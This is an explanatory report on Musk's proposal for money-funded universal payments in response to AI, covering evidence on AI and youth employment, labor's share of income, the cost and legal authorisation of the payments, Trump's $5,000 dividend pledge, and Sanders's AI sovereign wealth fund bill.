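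Bond yields offer another check on Musk's prediction of deflation. Suppose prices rise by 3 percent a year for two years and then fall by 3 percent a year for eight. An investor who bought a 10-year Treasury note yielding 4.92 percent, and reinvested the interest at the same rate, would end up with about 94 percent more purchasing power, a real return of almost 7 percent a year from one of the safest investments. If many investors expected this deflation, they would buy these notes and push the yield down.

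High yields are weaker evidence against an AI boom, because a boom would push up real interest rates. Investors may also want higher yields to lend to a government that borrows around $2 trillion a year. Axios reported in September that the Treasury was already intervening to hold down long-term rates, so yields might otherwise have been even higher.

Prices could also fall without an AI boom if the Fed slowed money growth enough. If M2 grew by 1 percent a year and output by 2.2 percent, prices would fall by about 1.2 percent a year at constant velocity. The Fed has no reason to aim for that, since its goal is 2 percent inflation.

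## Whether AI is causing the unemployment the payments would answer

In his April 2026 post, Musk proposed federal checks as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. American payroll records through June 2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI, but they do show fewer young people working in the occupations most exposed to it. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

Widerquist observed in April that US unemployment was no higher than in the 1960s, despite half a century of automation. Even a sharp rise in unemployment would not prove Musk right, because ordinary recessions also put people out of work. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would climb quickly as fewer people produced the same goods. So far, output per hour has grown at close to its recent average.

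### Young workers in American payroll data

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using ratings of how easily a language model could take over each task.

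Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the other three fifths, it rose by about 10 percent. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed occupations at the start, there are now 89, and there would be 110 if those occupations had kept pace:

89 / 110 ≈ 0.81

That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent, compared with about 6 percent for total employment at these firms.

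Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would amount to less than 1.2 percent of total employment at these firms. The gap is 21 jobs per 100 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations. Those occupations employed 57 percent of the age group, which makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss, so employment of the whole age group fell by only 1.9 percent.

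The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Young workers in all occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI. This matters for Musk's argument because weak hiring may barely affect the unemployment rate. A graduate who can't find a first job counts as unemployed only while looking for one, not if she returns to school or works in a restaurant instead.

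Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do, which distinguish requests to carry out a task from requests for help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over tasks, but not in the same way where they mostly seek help. Among workers in their forties, employment grew slightly faster where AI was used more as an aid. One possible reason is that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn from experience. The researchers cite a 2011 work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor for this idea.

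### Other explanations for the gap

US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing can make companies stop hiring. Remote work is another possible cause. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research finding that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people, who may be harder to train remotely.

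Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged behind growth for the same age group in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
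| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, possibly chance |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains only a little. Adjusting for education roughly halves it. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so if demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the drop could look like an effect of AI. But AI may itself have reduced that demand by doing the work that college prepares people for. In that case, adjusting for education would remove part of the real effect.

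Another reason for caution is that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which includes few very small firms, than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, traces that difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. The researchers present the results as a description of the job market, not an estimate of what AI caused.

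Still, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A general slump in demand for graduates would not obviously explain why the losses are concentrated in occupations where AI is used to automate tasks, or why experienced workers in those occupations have done well. Government administrative data show broadly similar patterns. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers in the United States and Britain have found weaker hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the decline, but the size of that part is unknown.

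### Fewer hires and fewer departures in France

French data show that hiring can fall sharply while the number of employees hardly changes. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the French central bank, combined official records of hires and departures with a survey of how companies use AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the study found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. It also found that the exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts.

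Departures from permanent jobs fell too, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. If an occupation had 1,000 young employees, with 200 joining and 200 leaving each year, a 28 percent drop in hires and a 23 percent drop in departures would mean that 144 joined and 154 left. The occupation would shrink by only 1 percent in a year, but people looking for a first job would have 28 percent fewer openings.

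Bergeaud and colleagues compared companies that use AI intensively with other companies and found no significant difference in total employment. The comparison covers employees of all ages, so it could easily miss a change in who gets hired. It also cannot show whether companies that use AI are taking business and jobs from competitors that don't.

### Little sign of an AI effect in Canada

Statistics Canada was more skeptical. Its November 2026 study found little reason to blame AI for the weak job market facing young Canadians, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in occupations with little exposure to AI.

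In an earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) looked at employment instead of hiring. They found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes or the trade dispute with the United States. In Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, almost 90 percent of Canadian firms that had adopted AI reported no change in their number of employees.

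### Why the results differ

Some of the studies measure employment, the number of people in work, and others measure hiring, the number who start jobs over a period. In the French example, hiring fell by 28 percent and employment by 1 percent, so a researcher could accurately report either a severe decline or hardly any. A change among young workers can also be hard to see in studies of all ages, because the young make up a small share of workers.

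| Study | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Ages 22–25, by exposure of occupation | Employment 19% short of less exposed occupations |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Ages 21–29, by exposure of occupation | Permanent hires down 28%, against 7.5% |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | All employees, by their employer's use of AI | No significant difference in employment |
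| Mehdi and Frenette, Canada | Workers by exposure of occupation | Employment generally up, regardless of exposure |

Definitions of exposure differ too. The main American ratings cover what a language model could do, while the Claude records show what people use one for. In France, a language model scored each task, taking into account how much expertise, physical presence and human contact the task requires. Mehdi and Frenette separately considered whether AI is likely to complement a worker. A surgeon's paperwork may be easy to automate while the operation is not, so the same job can rank high on one scale and low on another.

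High exposure to AI does not necessarily reduce employment. The French researchers put translators among the most exposed workers. In a 2023 report described by Reason, the journalist Timothy Lee found that AI had made translation cheaper and that customers were buying more of it. Some translators moved into legal and medical texts, some used AI to work faster, and some left the field. If the price of a page halves and customers order three times as many pages, spending on translation rises by 50 percent, but whether translators gain depends on how much of each page still needs a person.

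A comparison between occupations measures only the difference between them. It would separate the effects of AI and a trade dispute fairly well if AI reduced hiring in exposed occupations and the dispute reduced it everywhere. It would work less well if AI also reduced hiring in all occupations. It could also exaggerate AI's effect if graduates shut out of exposed jobs took less exposed ones. If such moves accounted for 3 percentage points of the 10 percent growth in less exposed American occupations, the shortfall without them would be 17 percent instead of 19.

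### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoff announcements are weaker evidence than missing job openings, though they draw more attention. A count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on the reasons employers give. Blaming AI can make a company that hired too many people look modern, while a company that is replacing staff with AI may prefer not to say so. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that the first layoffs attributed to AI were mainly in finance and information technology, and warned that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for cuts made for other reasons.

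Even an accurate count of layoffs would miss most of the change in the American and French data, because an employer who doesn't replace a junior analyst after she resigns has laid off nobody. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors cite a 2026 study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI in California, but Signal49 described AI layoffs in Canada as "largely non-existent". According to DG Trésor, existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies' use of AI remains modest.

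### Income moving from wages to owners

Payments could have a purpose even if almost everyone kept a job. AI might raise profits faster than pay, so that people who live on wages receive a shrinking part of what the economy produces. Economists track this with labor's share of income:

labor's share = employee compensation / gross domestic income

Compensation includes wages and benefits such as health insurance. Gross domestic income is all the income from producing goods and services in the country. In principle it equals GDP, because every dollar spent on a new product becomes income for someone or for the government.

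*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), in the International Business Times, reported that employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

A falling share does not mean that pay is falling. If an economy with $100 of income pays $50 to employees, and AI adds $4 of income of which employees get $1, their pay rises by 2 percent while their share drops to 49 percent. Nor does a falling share have to involve AI. Several other forces have been at work in 2026:

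- Tariffs count as part of domestic income but go to the government. If new tariffs worth 1 percent of GDP raised prices by the same amount and pay stayed level, labor's share would fall from 50 to 49.5 percent.
- Prices can rise faster than labor costs. If labor costs per unit of output grow by 2.4 percent, as they did in 2025, and businesses raise prices by 4 percent, a 50 percent share falls to about 49.2 percent. Expensive oil, for instance, increases the profits of American producers.
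- Depreciation, the loss of value as equipment ages, also counts toward domestic income. Data centers full of chips that soon become outdated add to it, although their owners cannot spend that money without running down their business.
- Income from self-employment falls outside employee compensation. A programmer who leaves a salaried job to work freelance lowers labor's measured share even if she earns the same.

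The job data give little reason to think that AI displacement has driven the decline so far. The missing jobs in the ADP sample are few and are among young workers, who tend to earn less. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also found changes in employment but not in base pay. AI could still have contributed by raising the profits of companies that sell or use it.

Labor's share of income gives a rough idea of how large a payment would need to be to make up for lost wages. With GDP at about $31.8 trillion, each percentage point that shifts from employees to owners is about $318 billion a year, or about $102 a month for each of about 260 million adults. Payments of $1,000 a month would therefore offset a fall of almost 10 points in labor's share.

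This second reason for payments fits poorly with Musk's idea of funding them with new money. When income moves from wages to profits, the money still exists but belongs to different people. Taxing some of the profits and sending the revenue to households would reverse the shift directly. Creating money would leave the profits with their owners and add to total spending, which makes sense only if those owners are spending too little to keep workers and factories busy.

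### Whether work will become optional

In the June conversation with Peter Diamandis that Rogelberg reported, Musk predicted that AI and robots would provide so much that they would "run out of things to do for humans". Work would then be optional, and checks would replace wages for nearly everyone, a far larger change than a bad job market for graduates.

Reason answers that machines have been taking over tasks for about 300 years while the total number of jobs has kept rising. It expects people to keep a comparative advantage, meaning some work in which they are least far behind, even when AI can do everything better. It also argues people value human company and will pay for it.

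Comparative advantage explains why people might still have useful work, but not why that work would pay enough to live on. If a robot can do an hour of a gardener's work for $3, and anyone can rent one, customers have little reason to pay the gardener more. Wages collapse for this reason in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, as long as machines are cheap and plentiful. The robot's price would not limit pay in jobs where customers insist on a person, but nobody knows how many such jobs there could be.

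The magazine also objects that a universal income would itself create joblessness by paying people to stay home when they should be looking for new work. The OpenResearch trial supports a milder version of this claim, since recipients worked one to two hours less a week.

Ioana Marinescu, one of the economists who studied Alaska's dividend, has also studied basic income as a practical response to AI, partly because of a gap in unemployment insurance. People must have worked before to qualify, which excludes many young people looking for a first job, the group whose prospects have worsened most in occupations exposed to AI. But Marinescu doubts that those who profit from AI will agree to pay, and told Fortune that "we don't yet know exactly who wins, who loses". Rogelberg wrote that economists doubt automation will spread as far and as fast as Musk expects.

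Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French companies in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI. Over the next three years, companies expected it to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment. Musk predicts that prices will fall as jobs are lost, but the companies did not expect to cut their selling prices significantly. Competition might force them to cut prices anyway, and forecasts by French firms may be a poor guide to the United States. If the companies are right, some workers will need help before AI lowers the cost of living.

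Widerquist thinks the focus on unemployment is a mistake. He argues that automation has already harmed workers through low and stagnant pay, inequality and uncertain employment, without steadily raising unemployment. A person whose skills become obsolete usually finds another job, but it may be at the bottom of the labor market, where he says the minimum wage buys less than it did in the 1950s. Vice President Vance also thinks AI is more likely to cause inequality than mass unemployment, but he opposes the payments Widerquist supports.

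Labor's share of income does not show whether Widerquist is right, because it counts both a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wages as employee compensation. His argument also does not depend on AI. If low and uncertain pay is the problem, the case for payments already applies in 2026, before any AI boom could make Musk's way of funding them safe.

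## What the payments would cost and who could authorise them

Musk has not named an amount, so any cost estimate has to assume one. The table uses three yearly amounts: $5,000, the single payment President Trump promised adult citizens in September 2026; $12,000, or $1,000 a month; and $60,000, which could plausibly count as a high income.

| Yearly payment | Cost for 260 million adults | Share of GDP | Share of federal spending | Cost for 245.3 million adults |
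|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1.30 trillion | 4% | 18% | $1.23 trillion |
| $12,000 | $3.12 trillion | 10% | 42% | $2.94 trillion |
| $60,000 | $15.60 trillion | 49% | 211% | $14.72 trillion |

The federal government spent $7.40 trillion and ran a $1.99 trillion deficit in the fiscal year that ended September 30, 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Lawder (2026) reported in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* that the deficit was about 6.2 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32.1 trillion.

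The last column uses a corrected number of recipients. The common figure of 260 million is the 2020 census count of all adults living in the country (Fortune, 2026), so it includes non-citizens. The Census Bureau estimates that there are 245.3 million adult citizens, according to *Donald Trump dangles $5,000 checks in last speech before midterms* (Matthews, 2026). With that number, $1,000 a month in new money would expand the money supply by 12.5 percent in the first year instead of 13.3 percent.

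Federal revenue in fiscal 2026 was $5.40 trillion, or about $20,800 for each of 260 million adults. Congress could not pay each adult $60,000 from existing taxes even if it stopped spending on pensions, health care, defense and interest.

### Gross and net cost

The table shows gross cost, the sum of all the payments. If a new tax helps to fund them, many people will receive a payment and pay the same amount back in tax. Net cost leaves out that money and counts only what moves from some people to others.

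If Congress paid each adult $12,000 and took back 50 cents for every dollar of other income, someone with no other income would keep the full $12,000. Someone who earned $10,000 would keep $7,000 of the payment, and someone who earned $24,000 or more would keep none of it.

Karl Widerquist, the UBI scholar, and the economist Jack Rossbach used this method to estimate the cost of ending official poverty in the United States. Their answer was only 2.67 percent of GDP, a figure that Widerquist cited in his reply to Musk's April post. In their plan, each adult receives $16,000 a year and each child $8,000. The official poverty line for a person living alone was $15,940 in 2024. For each household, they calculated

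net benefit = payments − 0.5 × other income

and added up the results that were above zero. A single adult breaks even at an income of $32,000, and a couple with two children at $96,000. The table shows how they get from the gross cost to the net cost, using household survey data for 2024.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Payments to everyone | 4,857 |
| Less payments to households that gain nothing after the tax | −3,043 |
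| Less tax on households that still gain | −1,030 |
| Net cost | 784 |

About 130 million people would gain overall. The estimate is so low because the tax recovers roughly five-sixths of the gross cost. Widerquist and Rossbach deliberately leave open who would provide the remaining $784 billion.

The tax would also be steep for people with modest earnings. A single worker earning $30,000 would lose 50 cents of each extra dollar to it, and about 20 cents more to existing federal income and payroll taxes. The estimate does not account for people working less in response. It also counts existing benefits as income, so a retiree with $16,000 from Social Security would keep only half of the new payment.

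Net cost rises faster than the payment. With $24,000 for each adult and $12,000 for each child, the estimated net cost is $1.93 trillion, or 6.59 percent of GDP. Payments that are 50 percent larger cost almost two and a half times as much, because every recipient gains more and people with higher incomes start to gain too. With a $60,000 payment, a single adult earning less than $120,000 would gain overall, so most of the country would be net recipients.

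Musk has not proposed such a tax. If the government borrowed or created the money and taxed none of it back, the gross cost would add to the national debt or the money supply.

### What Congress would have to pass

The Treasury cannot send people money on its own. The appropriations clause in Article I of the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". Congress has to pass a bill, and then either the president has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto. Federal officials who spend more than Congress has provided violate the Antideficiency Act.

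Congress authorised the pandemic checks in three laws. It made each payment a refundable tax credit, which the government pays in cash to anyone who owes less tax than the credit is worth. It also told the Treasury to pay the credit before people filed their next tax return. The money came from a standing appropriation for tax refunds.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used tax returns and benefit records to work out who qualified and for how much. The Treasury's payments bureau then sent bank transfers, paper checks and prepaid debit cards. The first transfers arrived about two weeks after President Trump signed the first law. People who didn't file taxes or receive federal benefits had to register, and they were the hardest to reach.

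Monthly payments could use much of the same system, and Social Security already pays about 70 million people every month. Congress would have to decide how long to authorise the payments. Social Security benefits continue without a yearly vote. If Congress approved Musk's payments one year at a time, a budget dispute could stop payments to people who had no other income.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome opposition. Congress can pass tax and spending bills with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, as it did for the third round of pandemic checks. But under Senate rules, a reconciliation bill normally can't increase deficits beyond the years it covers, usually ten. Without new taxes, the payments would therefore need either an end date or 60 votes.

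Congress would probably have to amend the Federal Reserve Act before the Fed could fund the payments by crediting the Treasury's account with new money. The Act allows the Fed to buy Treasury bonds only in the open market, from investors and dealers, and not from the Treasury itself.

### How the debt limit could interrupt payments

The debt limit is a legal cap on the total the Treasury can owe. It can stop the Treasury from borrowing to pay for spending Congress has already approved, but it does not authorize spending. Congress raised the cap by $5 trillion in 2025, to $41.1 trillion, according to Roll Call (2026), and the debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026.

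The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, calculated that the Treasury had less than $1.4 trillion left to borrow under the debt limit on August 10, and projected that the debt would reach the limit in May 2027. Lou Crandall, an economist at the investment adviser Wrightson ICAP, told Roll Call that he guessed February or March.

After that day, the Treasury could still spend incoming taxes and its cash balance, and it could use what officials call extraordinary measures, such as suspending investments in certain government trust funds. NTU projects that these would last until about February 2028.

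A single $5,000 payment to 260 million adults would have used up nearly all of the $1.4 trillion in borrowing room that remained in August. Payments of $1,000 a month would add $260 billion to monthly borrowing, on top of an ordinary deficit of about $166 billion. Together, the monthly payments and the deficit would use up the $1.4 trillion in just over three months.

Bonds the Fed owns also count toward the debt limit, so the payments would use up room under it even if the Fed created the money by buying bonds.

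### Trump's $5,000 pledge

On September 9, 2026, Trump told the Republican midterm convention in Dallas that he would pay every adult citizen a $5,000 "dividend" if the party won both the House and the Senate. Recipients would have to spend the money in the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump's $5,000 dividend proposal could add $1.2T to federal deficit, analysts say*. Trump repeated the promise the night before the election, but Matthews noted that he did not say how the government would enforce the spending condition or when it would pay.

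The pledge is the closest recent test of Musk's idea, although Trump offered only one payment and did not present it as an answer to AI. It quickly raised the question of who would pay. Trump suggested that economic growth would fund it, Vance pointed to tariffs, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the money would not come from taxpayers. None of them produced a detailed plan.

Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group that estimates the effects of federal policies, estimated that paying all adults would cost about $1.35 trillion. Vance had said that the wealthy would not get checks, so Smetters also tried a household income limit of $400,000, which lowered the estimate to about $1.15 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026) reported both figures in *Trump’s $5,000 ‘dividend’ is really a $1.15 trillion hole in the deficit*. The difference equals $5,000 payments to 40 million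 people. Fewer than one in twenty American households earn more than $400,000, too few to account for the difference, so the lower estimate probably leaves out noncitizens too.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a nonpartisan group that wants smaller deficits, estimated in *$5,000 Dividends Would Cost $1.2 Trillion* that the payments would cost just over $1.2 trillion and raise the projected 2027 deficit to $3.1 trillion, or 9.4 percent of GDP. If the Treasury borrowed $1.2 trillion at the September yield on 10-year notes, 4.92 percent, the interest would be about $59 billion a year.

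Tariffs could not have covered the bill. Reuters reported that they brought in about $173 billion in fiscal 2026, after the government refunded $145 billion because the Supreme Court had struck down many of them. York estimated in *No, Tariffs Can’t Fund $5,000 Dividends to All Adult US Citizens* that Trump's new tariffs would raise a net $125 billion in 2027, about a tenth of the cost. CRFB's *“Election Dividends” Would Explode Deficit and Worsen Inflation* pointed out that deficit projections already include tariff revenue, so spending it on checks would still add to the debt.

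In November 2025, Trump had similarly promised a "tariff dividend" of at least $2,000 for everyone except people with high incomes. Each round would cost about $600 billion if it were designed like the pandemic checks and included children, according to CRFB's *Tariff Dividends Could Cost $600 Billion Per Year*. Tariffs had raised $195 billion in the fiscal year that had just ended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had not discussed the idea with Trump and that the benefit might come as tax cuts instead of checks, Fortune (2025) reported. Like the earlier DOGE dividend, the tariff dividend was never paid.

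### Whether Trump needed Congress

The day after his Dallas speech, Trump told CBS News that Congress would approve the payments if necessary, adding, "But we think not", according to ABC News' *Reality check* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, disagreed, saying on September 13 that lawmakers would have to approve the money (Gunn, *House speaker says $5,000 'Trump Dividend' needs congressional approval*, 2026).

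Johnson's view fits the appropriations clause, and Trump identified no existing law that would let him make the payments. A conservative economist quoted in *Can Trump Really Give Every Adult American $5K Check?* (Mitchell, 2026) said the president had no fund to draw on and that courts would probably stop the Treasury if it tried to pay anyway.

ABC News wrote that the plan would need 60 Senate votes and that Democrats were signaling strong opposition. But Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, raised the possibility of using reconciliation, which would have allowed a united Republican majority to pass the payments without any Democratic votes.

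Republicans were divided over the checks. Senator Susan Collins called them "extraordinarily costly", and Representative Thomas Massie accused Trump of trying to buy votes. Representative Chip Roy objected that the checks would make people dependent on the government, an argument similar to the one Vance had made against redistribution in June.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, so Trump's condition for the payments was not met. Gioino (2026), in *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress*, noted that the checks would have needed legislation whichever party won. Williams (2026) reported in *What Happened to Trump's $5,000 Checks?* that a week after the election there was still no law, eligibility process or payment schedule. Because Congress never voted on the payments, nobody knows whether a Republican majority would have approved them.

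### Why Smetters expected so little inflation

Smetters estimated that people would spend about $400 billion of the money within two quarters. He expected this to add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to inflation over the year after the payments.

The cost of $1.35 trillion equals 5.7 percent of the M2 money supply. If the Fed created all the money for the payments, and velocity and output did not change, prices would rise by 5.7 percent, more than ten times Smetters's estimate.

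Part of the gap arises because Lichtenberg expected the government to borrow the money. If the public bought the bonds, M2 would not grow, and any effect on prices would have to come from people spending existing money faster.

The calculations also assume different rates of spending. At a velocity of 1.41, $1.35 trillion of new money would add about $1.9 trillion to annual spending. Smetters expected people to spend only about 30 percent of their payments in the first half year, and to save the rest for a time or use it to pay off debts.

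Only part of any extra spending turns into higher prices. The $400 billion is about 1.2 percent of annual GDP, so it would raise prices by roughly that much over the year if domestic output and imports did not increase. Smetters's lower figure implies that most of the money would buy additional output or imports, or would affect prices only after the year he considered.

His estimate is low even compared with others that start from spending. Jason Furman estimated that $2,000 checks would add about one percentage point. That implies an increase of 2 to 4.5 points for $1.35 trillion, depending on whether those checks would cost $300 billion or $600 billion. Furman was looking at a longer period, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. CRFB gave no figure, but judged that the economy was already near its potential, so businesses would have had limited room to meet new demand.

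Ryan Young, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, told Fox Business that the Fed would probably have to raise interest rates to counter the inflation. Smetters declined to forecast rates because he could not know how the Treasury and the Fed would react.

### The same payments in a larger economy

Musk's proposal faces the same legal obstacles as Trump's did. No matter how productive robots become, Congress must approve the spending, and the debt limit will restrict borrowing unless Congress raises or repeals it.

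Smetters's inflation estimate is much less useful for judging Musk's plan. For the same number of recipients, payments of $1,000 a month would cost 2.4 times as much in the first year as the $5,000 checks, so scaling up his range gives 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. That is almost certainly too low, because the payments would recur every year, people tend to spend more of an income they expect to keep, and new money would add to M2.

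One of the main objections to Trump's checks also depends on the state of the economy. A former Trump economic adviser told Mitchell that the checks would increase demand without increasing supply. Musk would answer that AI and robots will provide the supply.

The cost would change most, because a payment with fixed purchasing power takes a smaller share of GDP as the economy grows. Widerquist and Rossbach found that their poverty-level income would have cost 9.35 percent of GDP in 1967, three and a half times its share in 2024. The share fell mainly because the poverty line rises with prices but not with the country's income.

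The next table shows how much federal revenue would have to grow, after inflation, to cover the payments and all existing spending without borrowing. It assumes revenue grows as fast as GDP and other spending stays at its 2026 level. The growth rates are the US average since 1947 and the 2030 rates in the substantial and extreme AI scenarios from Korinek, Jones and colleagues.

| Yearly payment | Revenue needed | Years at 3.1% growth | Years at 5.4% | Years at 15.4% |
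|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.6 times today's | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| $12,000 | 1.9 times today's | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| $60,000 | 4.3 times today's | 47 | 28 | 10 |

If growth stayed at the extreme rate, ordinary taxes could pay for a high income within about ten years. The government would not need to create money for it, and Musk's argument about the money supply would matter much less.

These timings are optimistic. Spending on pensions and health care is likely to rise as the population ages. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls, so revenue could grow more slowly than GDP if AI moved income from wages to company profits. Congress might then have to tax profits more heavily just to keep revenue growing as fast as the economy.

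People's idea of a high income would probably change as well. In an economy more than four times as large, $60,000 would buy what it buys now but might look modest next to the incomes of people who owned the robots. If Congress raised the payment in line with GDP to prevent that, the gross cost would stay at 49 percent of GDP.

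## Payments compared with public ownership of AI companies

Musk wrote that sending people money from the Treasury would be "better" than public ownership of part of the AI industry. Two versions of public ownership were under discussion in Washington in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted a law giving the public half of every large AI company. President Trump was considering much smaller stakes that the companies would hand over voluntarily.

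### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on June 18, two days before Musk's post. It would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in stock instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares until the Treasury held 50 percent of the total. In an example from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, because 50 new shares would give the Treasury only a third. The company would own the same assets as before, but someone who had held 10 percent of it would now hold 5 percent. Whenever the company issued more shares later, for instance to pay employees, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

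The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, the chips and other hardware in them, large AI models or advanced robots. That covers Nvidia and other chipmakers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would cover Tesla's humanoid robots once Tesla sold enough of them. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, and the public would own half of only those operations. Google would have to separate its AI models from its search engine, which now depends on them.

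The threshold steeply penalizes growth. A company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its stock. An investor in a promising start-up would have to allow for that loss from the beginning.

A new seven-member commission inside the Treasury would run the fund. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could belong to one party, none could own AI stock, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

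The commission would vote all the public's shares and choose as many directors of each company as those votes allowed. Half the votes is just short of a majority, but it is enough to block any proposal that needs one. The commission and its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect directors who pursue these goals even if doing so reduces the company's profits.

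Each year, up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, could go to direct payments and to public needs such as health care, education and housing. The bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says the fund "will distribute" this amount, but the bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate it. Congress would still have to pass a spending law before anyone received money, and it could spend the full amount on hospitals and schools rather than direct payments.

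The bill also lists Musk among the industry leaders who support such a fund, citing his April post about a universal high income. In that post, he called for federal checks, but not for a fund or a tax on AI companies.

### What half of the AI industry would pay

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at the valuations of June 2026, which implies that the companies were worth about $14 trillion. If the fund paid out 3 percent a year and Congress divided all of it among 260 million adults, each would receive

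0.03 × $7 trillion / 260 million ≈ $808 a year

or about $67 a month. At the bill's maximum of 5 percent, the figure is $1,346 a year before running costs. Sanders's office promised more than $1,000 a year at that rate because it counted children too.

| Total value of the companies | Public half | Per adult at 3% | Per adult at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $404 | $673 |
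| $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $808 | $1,346 |
| $50 trillion | $25 trillion | $2,885 | $4,808 |
| $208 trillion | $104 trillion | $12,000 | $20,000 |

For the fund to pay every adult $1,000 a month by paying out 3 percent of its assets each year, the companies would have to be worth about 15 times as much as in June 2026. If their value grew by 20 percent a year, that would take about 15 years. The fund would then own assets worth more than three times the current annual output of the United States.

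The fund would also need cash, which shares do not always provide. Many fast-growing companies pay no dividends because they reinvest everything they earn, and some AI companies have yet to make a profit. Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares. The commission could still sell some, but if it sold 3 percent of the fund's holdings every year, the fund's 50 percent stake would shrink to about 37 percent within a decade. It could instead use its votes to press for dividends, which would leave the companies less to invest.

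Funding payments through public ownership has one clear advantage over Musk's proposal. Dividends and share sales, like taxes, move existing money to the public without adding to the money supply, so the payments would not depend on output growing as fast as newly created money.

### Trump's smaller stakes

Trump raised the idea with reporters aboard Air Force One on June 5. He described arrangements in which the public "essentially becomes a partner" with AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasted his voluntary stakes with Sanders's compulsory levy and calculated that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Divided among 260 million adults, that would be a one-time payment of about $231 each.

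Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do with the shares. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Shares in a Trump Account would belong to the child, and Congress wouldn't have to vote each year to keep them there, but they would provide no income to adults who lose their jobs to AI.

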